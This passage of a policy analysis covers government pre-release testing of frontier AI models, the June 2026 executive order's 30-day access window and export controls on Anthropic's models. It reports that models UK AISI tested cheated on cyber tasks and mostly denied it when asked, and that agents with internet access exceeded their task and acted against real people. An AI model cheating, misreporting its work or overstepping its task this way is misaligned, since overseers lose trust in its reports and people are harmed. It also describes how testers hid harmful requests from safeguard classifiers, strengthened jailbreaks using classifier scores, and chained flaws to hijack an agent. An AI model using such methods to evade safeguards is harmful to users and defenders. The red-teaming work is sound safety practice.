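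NIST's summary records no changes by Anthropic in response, so it is unclear what the company did with the findings. Much more is public about the testers' later work. On September 12, 2025, both companies published accounts of a year of cooperation with the two institutes, by then renamed CAISI and the AI Security Institute (still abbreviated UK AISI).

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access at several stages of model development. Government testers received prototypes of the company's classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks. They also received versions of models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, and internal documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. They could also see the scores that the classifiers gave to their attacks. A tester who can see these scores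 knows whether an attack nearly worked, and can improve it much faster than one who sees only a refusal.

The testers found several ways to hide harmful requests from the classifiers. They also built automated systems that turned weak attacks into stronger ones. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually. In response to one universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many requests, it redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

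OpenAI gave the two institutes different jobs, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user, and found two. Its staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

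CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand how the product worked, but it tested attacks on the released version. Early access therefore contributed to a discovery made after release. An accurate record of whether CAISI had early access would not show when the government learned of the danger.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards and versions of models with reduced safeguards. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored for misuse, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products, and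 to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. It then gave UK AISI the improved safeguards to attack again.

OpenAI reported that by the end of testing, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. By then, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and triggered many alerts, so an ordinary attacker would probably lose their account before succeeding. This outcome is better than the number of fixes alone suggests, because it concerns how hard the whole system is to break.

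Most of this evidence comes from companies that had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers had in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST (2025) referred readers to the companies' accounts for the security improvements. Outsiders therefore have reasonably good evidence of the depth of access, but must rely mostly on the companies' claims about the improvements.

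Both companies argued that continuing cooperation finds more than a single test does. OpenAI wrote that it can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". This argument suits a developer that would rather avoid a fixed test before every launch, but it fits the evidence from 2024, when the institutes themselves asked for longer tests. Continuing access should probably begin before release, when a developer can still change its safeguards without leaving users exposed. Anthropic later withheld pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

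The two institutes were still working together in summer 2026. On July 23, NIST published a joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so this assessment, like the GLM-5.2 assessment, suggests that the June pause in CAISI's public reports did not cover foreign models.

### What a test can establish

Officials can usually learn more from a success in a capability test than from a failure. An agent that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right instructions in time. A success still needs checking, because the model may have cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five had cheated,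 and most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore need to read how a model reached its answer, as American cyber specialists did in the o1 test, rather than rely on an automatic score.

A result also applies only to the version tested and can go out of date quickly. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. About a month later, it tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version solved one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. A government still relying on the April result in May would have been wrong about the newer version, which had the same name.

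Test networks are also easier targets than many real ones. The ranges in the April test had no active defenders or security tools, as The Decoder noted, so the results could not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a cyber test and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and it was ready to resume most testing by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even if a developer had given UK AISI a new model during the pause, the institute could not have run some of the most important tests on it.

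UK AISI's latest results show a large advance in cyber capabilities since the joint tests. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The range simulates a company network with stronger security than UK AISI's earlier ranges. Its designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

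GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The public version might therefore do much worse against a real company. Still, two years earlier, o1 had failed every competition challenge that took the first human team more than 75 minutes.

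The speed of these runs also affects how much time testers need. UK AISI had spent part of 2026 building harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Once a range exists, a dozen attempts of a few hours each can fit into a few days, so a government that prepares its tests in advance can learn a good deal even from short access.

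## The June 2026 executive order and its 30-day window

Neither the announcements of the memoranda nor the reports on the joint tests disclosed how many days officials had with a model before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, specifies up to 30 days. The order is public, but the framework that agencies wrote to carry it out is not, so outsiders know much less about what happens during the window than about its maximum length.

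### What section 3 provides

Most of the order is about defending computer networks. For example, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3, on early access to models, is meant to give those defenders a head start.

In section 3(a), Trump directed the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". In the text the White House issued, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security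 Agency (CISA), among others.

The drafting is loose here. The words "such a determination" follow a phrase about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director decides only where the threshold lies. Commentators generally think the director also decides which models exceed it. The drafters probably meant this, since the section names nobody else to decide.

Under section 3(b), the departments had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". Trusted partners are organizations that get a covered model before the public does, partly so they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

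Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Trump gave up little by including it, because the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, as an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out. Section 3(c) also does not cancel agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

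Under Section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights for anyone. If a government employee leaked a company's unreleased model, the company could not rely on the order in court, though it might have other grounds to sue.

### When the 30 days begin and end

Under the White House's text, the government's access lasts at most 30 days and comes before the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Suppose a company's staff begin using a new model in January 2027, and the company plans to give it to trusted partners on April 1 and to the public on May 1.

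| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 15 | The company's staff begin using the model |
| March 2 | Earliest start of the government's 30 days |
| April 1 | Trusted partners receive the model |
| May 1 | The public receives the model |

The 30 days count backward from April 1, so officials first receive the model on March 2. By then the company's staff have been using it for 46 days. If a thief copied the weights in February, or the model misbehaved inside the company's systems that month, it would happen before the government's window opened. Internal use does not open the window, so the window would never open for a very capable model that a company kept for its own use and never released.

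Officials might hear of the model sooner, because the company can ask at any stage of development whether it is covered. But the order does not explain how the NSA would measure a model it does not have. The company might supply a copy for measurement before March 2, or the measurement might take up part of the 30 days, leaving officials less time for everything else.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so the company could hand over the model on March 30 and still comply with the text. Because the period depends on a planned date, it changes when the plan does. If a rival's launch led the company to move the partner release up to March 16, officials who had received the model on March 2 would have had 14 days, and the order has no penalty for shortening the period this way.

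Many accounts shorten the rule to "30 days before release" without saying which release. The White House's own summary gave the government and trusted partners access up to 30 days before public release, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. On that reading, the government and its partners would both receive the model on April 1, and officials would have it 30 days before the public instead of 60. The order's text is more authoritative, but agencies may have followed the summary when they wrote the framework.

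The text does not cover a developer that skips the partners and releases a model directly to the public. Counting back from the public release would be the natural substitute.

### Why 30 days and not 90

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Gizmodo reproduced the full draft in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Section 3 of the draft is nearly identical to section 3 of the final order, except that the draft let the government have access for up to 90 days.

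Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) mistakenly describes the disclaimer in section 3(c) as another addition to the final order; the leaked draft already contained it. The process was voluntary in both versions, and the only substantive change in section 3 was the length of the window.

Trump said the draft "gets in the way" of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed parts of the draft. OpenAI reportedly supported it. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, CNN) reported that some companies wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days.

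The main argument for a long window is that testing and repair take time. Staff in the 2024 joint tests spent part of their time fixing their own tools, and repairing other people's systems can take longer. A rural hospital that learns of a flaw in a system may have to wait for a supplier to write a fix and then find a night when it can turn the system off. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists, among the order's possible weaknesses, a review too short to identify risks.

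The main argument against a long window is that it could delay release. In the example above, 90 days before April 1 is January 1, two weeks before the company's own staff begin using the model. The company could hand over an unfinished version, which might differ considerably from the one it later released, or it could wait until January 15 and postpone its partner release to April 15. A 30-day window would not delay this company's release, because it had already planned to spend March on its own testing.

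A longer window also means more models under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, if all six were covered, officials would be reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day window, about two with a 30-day window, and about one with a 14-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the government's testing center had the resources to review so many models at once under the longer window, though they still thought the draft's drawbacks were worth accepting.

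According to PPC Land, critics of the 90-day window worried that it could also prevent companies from sharing models during that time with allied governments that run their own tests. A longer window would also increase a risk that the Congressional Research Service raises about the order in general, which is that sensitive details of many models would collect in federal systems and attract thieves.

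Trump settled on 30 days. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) attributes this to a concern that a longer window might slow American innovation. If the government has its tests ready, 30 days is probably enough to learn a good deal about a model. It is less likely to be enough to fix any problems, but much of that work would happen between partner release and public release. The order sets no minimum for that period, so a developer could give partners the model on April 1 and release it to everyone on April 2.

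### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on August 1. On August 3, a White House official said it had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies. 高 reported that the participants were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, so the framework may not have been quite finished.

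The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires neither publication of the framework nor secrecy for all of it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. If that is right, the White House could publish the framework without declassifying anything.

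Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the government would join the review. The sources said "employees" would have limited access during the 30 days. They presumably meant government employees, since the order asks for protection against insiders, but Axios did not specify. If the limit applied to the developer's own staff, it would restrict internal use.

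The framework excludes open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The order itself has no such limit, so agencies narrowed its scope when they carried it out. This exclusion is strange because testing before release is the only chance to influence what criminals get from an open model. The administration may have judged that open models were not yet capable enough to matter, or that a voluntary American process would miss the Chinese ones anyway.

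Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. This makes the test results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to change the model. A near-final version is also hard to provide if the window closes before trusted partners receive the model and the developer plans to improve it while they use it.

The White House had not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) found the same on October 13 in *The Many Open Questions*, and there was no sign of publication by early December. By then the administration was announcing dates for a different arrangement, the September safety pact, under which six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire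 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Those auditors would work for the companies, so their access should not count as government access under the order.

### Disputes over the design

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the NSA could catch a mistake. If faulty tools lowered a model's score, as they did in the 2024 tests, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the public would not know that the NSA had measured it.

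The Federation proposes that research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. They already work for the Pentagon in secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor would take time, and the window is only 30 days, but the Federation considers the delay manageable.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks and the passing score could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of tasks might give attackers ideas. But outside assessors with security clearances could run secret tests, so secrecy does not justify leaving everything to one agency. The duty to consult other officials offers some protection, though most of them answer to the same president.

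Tech Policy Press contrasts the order with government reviews of drugs and vehicles, which use published criteria and leave records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is a little unfair, because regulators can keep a drug off the market and section 3 gives officials no such power over a model. Still, a company may care a great deal about being covered by the order, since that determines whether officials ask to see its next product.

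Critics also object to the lack of published criteria for trusted partners. If two regional power companies use the same control software and only one becomes a trusted partner, it can search for flaws a month before the other. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but warned that helping to choose partners lets officials favor some organizations over others, and that those left out may be less prepared for new attacks. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does. That seems a fair compromise, because the government could publish the criteria without giving attackers a list of partners to steal a model from.

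The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside section 3. The White House defended a narrow scope in a social media post that Fortune (2026) quoted. It wrote that it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Just Security offers a better defense, arguing that cyber capability is unusually easy to test. Testers can check directly whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploits it. They have no equally direct test of whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon. But when a model fails to exploit a flaw, the testers may be at fault, so even a cyber threshold depends on their skill.

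The order's narrow scope also matters less than it would if the order stood alone. Under the testing center's separate agreements with developers, officials may examine a model for biological and chemical dangers even if the order does not cover it. The August framework may also be broader, since its reported definition refers to national security risks in general.

### Recording terms that are secret

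The table separates what the order provides from what Axios reported about the framework in August, and shows what outsiders still cannot find out.

| Term | In the order | Reported in August 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | The threshold and which models exceed it |
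| Length of access | Up to 30 days before planned release to other trusted partners | 30-day review before release | How long officials actually get |
| What officials receive | "Access" | Models stored in high-security environments, as close to public release as possible | Whether they get the weights or versions with reduced safeguards |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | No list or criteria | Whether foreign governments qualify |
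| Ending access | Participation is voluntary | Nothing | Notice periods and what happens to the government's copies |

The gaps affect depth of access most. If the government stores a model in its own secure environment, it may hold the weights, which would permit much deeper study than sending questions to a company's servers. But a developer could also run the secure environment and let officials connect to it, so the word "stored" alone doesn't establish deep access.

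Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from a company's behavior. Suppose a developer releases a powerful model and nobody mentions a government review. The NSA may have found that the model was not covered, the developer may have declined to take part, or the developer may have given officials the full 30 days and kept quiet because of a nondisclosure agreement. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart, even though they would show very different things about what the government can do.

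Most of the people who could correct a mistaken account cannot or will not do so. Participating companies may have promised confidentiality. Companies outside the process have not read the rules, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. According to 高, five Democratic senators asked the White House before the August meeting which criteria it used to assess models. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters more because Washington has asked to test new models first.

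A coder can still record useful values by attaching a source and a date to each. "Up to 30 days, from the order of June 2, 2026" is well supported. "Closed models only" relies on unnamed sources from August, so it deserves lower confidence. The actual length of access should stay "unknown", because entering 30 days would treat a maximum as a measurement and make every participating company look equally cooperative.

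Even the well-supported values can go out of date without outsiders noticing. Trump would have to sign a new order to change the 30 days in the text, and the public would probably hear about it. But the text says "up to 30", so agencies and developers could agree on a standard period of 14 days in the unpublished framework, and the public entry would stay the same.

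## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any authority to license AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide the same evening, and one became publicly available again on July 1. The department acted under export law, not the executive order, even though government testers had worked on the models' safeguards before release.

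### Testing and release

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), credits Mythos 5 with the strongest cyber capabilities of any model. The company gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software, and made Fable 5 available to everyone. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered instead.

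In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic did not say which American agencies took part, how many days they had or which copy of the model they received.

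Anthropic released both models on June 9. The company and the government later disagreed about whether officials had accepted the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said it had told officials the planned date several times and they had not objected. Officials remembered more friction. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the new executive order. One official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, but this may refer to calls on June 12, after the models were public.

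All of these accounts could be true. One agency may have tested the model without complaint while another wanted to stop it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before the launch. Nobody had the formal power to approve the release. The executive order was a week old, and the framework for carrying it out was not due until August. It would have been reasonable for Anthropic to take silence as consent and for officials to say afterwards that they had approved nothing.

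The NSA's concern came partly from an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations to receive access, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the White House, officials first threatened export controls when they learned that a foreign entity with Chinese ties had access. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off the firm without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

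### The letter of June 12

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic about the finding. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. People close to Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details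 of the threat. They denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Most of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it doesn't establish who was being unreasonable.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including the company's own employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at such short notice. So by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, it had shut off both models for every customer worldwide.

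### How serious the reported flaw was

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the results minor. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including a competitor's, could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

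The public evidence about the flaw favors Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from someone the company gave the report to. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have settled the matter by publishing its own findings, but days before the letter, officials had told it to pause its public reports.

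Officials may have been worried about more than this flaw. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a single unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If officials mainly wanted time to prepare, showing that the flaw was minor would not have satisfied them.

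### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter lifting Mythos 5's license requirement for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered about 100 American government agencies and companies, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline because the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet cleared it. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

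| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Glasswing partners | The public |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Approved US organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them | No customers |
| July 1 | Approved US organizations; other partners still waiting | The public |

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, because Anthropic knew every Mythos 5 customer by name and officials could approve a list. Fable 5 was open to people Anthropic didn't know, and its safety depended on its safeguards.

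Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised government partners expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered the testers computing power for their research and staff to work alongside them. The dispute therefore left officials with a promise of deeper access than before, although the promise was still voluntary.

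### Whether using a model is an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a license for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. It also covers some transfers within the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law can treat this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export, which is why the letter applied to foreign nationals inside the United States.

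Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that specified transactions now need a license. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new regulation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Banning access by every foreign national in the world was a new use of them.

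The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on computers the company controls. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

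Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to Fable 5 with access to ordinary software. Export rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. A Fable 5 user gets less than someone who receives a program's object code.

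Lutnick's stated grounds also fit the ban poorly. One was a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also covered people such as a nurse in Norway. The other was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for widely distributed software, and some lawyers saw a free-speech problem.

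The government also had serious arguments. Loveless pointed out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export law has always covered intangible technology and software. On this view, officials who believe that foreigners could unlock a model's dangerous abilities should stop access first and settle the technical questions later. Foreign companies can also train competing models on a model's answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has often complained about.

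Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible at first sight, because some answers might count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build tools for cyberattacks. But this would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein thought export law applied most clearly to the weights. A control on the weights alone, however, would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users, so the government's case was weakest for ordinary users, whom the order affected most.

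Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organization LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn it. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

A legally doubtful power can still be effective when a company can't easily wait for a court to rule on it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and each day offline gave its customers a reason to try a competitor, so negotiating was probably quicker than waiting for a judge. The government could also act quickly because few people had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to.

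### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and that it limited the release at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

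Accounts differ on how much control officials had over which partners got access. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but The Next Web (2026) described partners "approved customer by customer". OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It also said the government's reviews were unsustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

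None of these accounts mentions a legal order against OpenAI, which complied with a request two weeks after Anthropic received its letter. The request went beyond the executive order, which does not give officials authority over how long the public must wait for a model once trusted partners have it.

### Whether voluntary access had become licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. By its account, the administration was deciding what standards models had to meet, who got them early and when the public could have them. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it considers the export controls an implicit threat to every later frontier release. It also warns that a president could use secret rules to favor a political ally or a company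 in which he had invested.

Some officials came close to confirming this view. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Lutnick used the usual word for a licensing decision when he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

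A similar criticism came from the other side of American politics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license.

Those who consider the system voluntary can cite the executive order's disclaimer and the lack of any duty to submit a model. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised both features on the day Trump signed the order. But Kristian Stout, the center's director of innovation policy, also warned that such a review could "grow teeth later".

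Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* gives the basic case against the licensing claim, which is that a developer can decline to take part if it bets that the government will not escalate. Reddy doubts that many would take this bet after what happened to Anthropic. The restrictions were also narrow. Lutnick's letter named two models from one company and remained in force for less than three weeks, and officials told Axios that they did not see other models then on the market as the same kind of threat.

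In June 2026 the administration had something closer to an informal veto over the most capable models, which it could use at short notice and without a published standard. This may be worse for a developer than licensing. A restaurant owner who wants a liquor license knows where to apply, what the inspectors will check and how to appeal a refusal, but developers had none of this. The critics who called the system "licensing" were right about the pressure, but it was less orderly than that word suggests.

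The critics' evidence is also mostly about release rather than access. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving government testers unreleased models since 2024, long before anyone threatened them with export controls. Lutnick's letter stopped distribution, and Anthropic offered deeper access in the negotiations that followed. Whether access was still voluntary depends on what would have happened to a developer that refused early testing and then released a model at Mythos's level. Neither company did this, so their cooperation does not show what would have happened. For June and July 2026, the best-supported coding is that access was legally voluntary but given under pressure.

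### Recording a power that comes from another law

Early access did not prevent a dispute in this case, perhaps because test results can fail to reach or persuade the officials who make decisions. Bessent heard about the flaw from the head of Amazon, not from the government's own testers. Officials could test a model and then calmly accept its release, but access alone does not make that scenario likely.

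Scenarios need a separate entry for legal powers that officials can use as pressure, even if the law has nothing to do with AI testing. A scenario writer who had read only the executive order would have concluded that the US government could not stop a release. The entry should give the law, who can invoke it, how fast it works and which models it reaches. In this case, these were export law, the commerce secretary, a few hours, and models that run on computers the company controls. The same letter would have done little about an open-weight model that people abroad had already downloaded.

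Such pressure also changes revocability. Anthropic could still have stopped sending models to the testers, but after June 12 it had to consider what else the government might do in response. Leaving became riskier although the terms of the agreement had not changed, so a coder should date the added risk separately from the terms. Pressure may also make access less useful. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned the order could discourage companies from being open with the government. A company has a reason to reveal fewer weaknesses if it expects officials to use them against it.

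The order also applied to foreign governments, according to Axios, so UK AISI, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, presumably could not use the model until the controls ended. If so, the US commerce secretary interrupted an arrangement that neither UK AISI nor Anthropic had chosen to end. For countries outside the United States, the list of those who can revoke access to an American model should therefore include the US government.

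## The UK's voluntary access and the US request to test first

The export-control letter of June 2026 probably interrupted British testing as a side effect. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Britain had no legal claim to the models, so its access depended on the companies' willingness and on a 2023 summit statement that committed them to very little.

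### What the Bletchley statement promised

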